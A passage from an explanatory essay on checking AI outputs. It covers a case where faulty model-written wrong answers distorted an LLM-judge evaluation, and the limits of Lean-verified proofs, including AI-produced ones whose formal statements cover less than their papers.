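which gives (29.2% − 25%) / (67% − 25%), or 10%. But this depends heavily on knowing *f*. If the person really rejected 23% of the correct outputs while the team assumed 25%, the estimate would be 5.7%. To measure *h* and *f*, the team needs outputs for which it already knows the right verdict.

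### Checking the examples that test the judge

Researchers often test LLM judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one deliberately wrong, and another model usually writes the wrong one. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes how wrong answers written this way misled him. He found that a judge called GLM picked the correct answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

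The result looked solid, having first appeared with 50 Turkish examples and persisted with 500. Ballı had a plausible explanation, that the model had probably seen little Turkish in training. When he had a different model write the wrong answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with one model's writing.

When he then read the examples, he found that none of the wrong answers from the original model was usable. 81% broke off after an opening such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments. He had limited the judge's replies to five tokens (words or parts of words), which was enough for "A" or "B", and had accidentally applied the same limit to the model that wrote the wrong answers. After he fixed this, GLM picked the correct answer every time.

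This is the oracle problem again, because nothing showed whether the examples used to check the judge were themselves correct. Voting would have hidden the fault, since a majority of three LLM judges still picked the correct answer 96% of the time.

Some examples are easier to check. Ballı had a program make wrong sentences by changing a number in correct ones, and deliberately made it skip 20 of the 50. A simple comparison of each sentence with its original found all 20 without anyone reading them. But this method produces only the kinds of error that someone has programmed, and those errors may look unnatural.

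Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 model-written examples from each source before calculating anything. If 30% are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty example, but it takes 44 if only 10% are faulty. This assumes that the reader recognises the fault, which is easy when an answer stops after two words but harder when an answer is supposed to be wrong but is true. Ballı examined only his own data, so the case doesn't show how common such faults are.

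### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a machine can take over much more of the judging. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software such as Lean to do the checking. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to read the steps to know the proof is valid.

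In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-produced proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can form a singularity, or break down, in finite time. OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2026), the AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to write and verify the Lean version.

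Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. A person has to check that it contains the right equations, conditions on the fluid and definition of a singularity. For example, Hales lists the result as "forced blowup", which means that an outside force acts on the fluid. The same claim without a force would be a different theorem, and Lean would accept a valid proof of either, even if its author had mislabelled it.

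Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses a type of number that includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers meet, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it, just as a test can pass because its assertion checks too little.

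Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked its main result.

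How much a person has to read to check a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. An expert can check the two-line version of Fermat's theorem at a glance. But the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement relied on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

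A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. An AI system that has to produce something Lean accepts can change the argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular one.

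Their criticism does not undermine the Lean proof. Someone who only wants to use the theorem can read the formal statement and its definitions and ignore the paper, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper still has to check its argument step by step.
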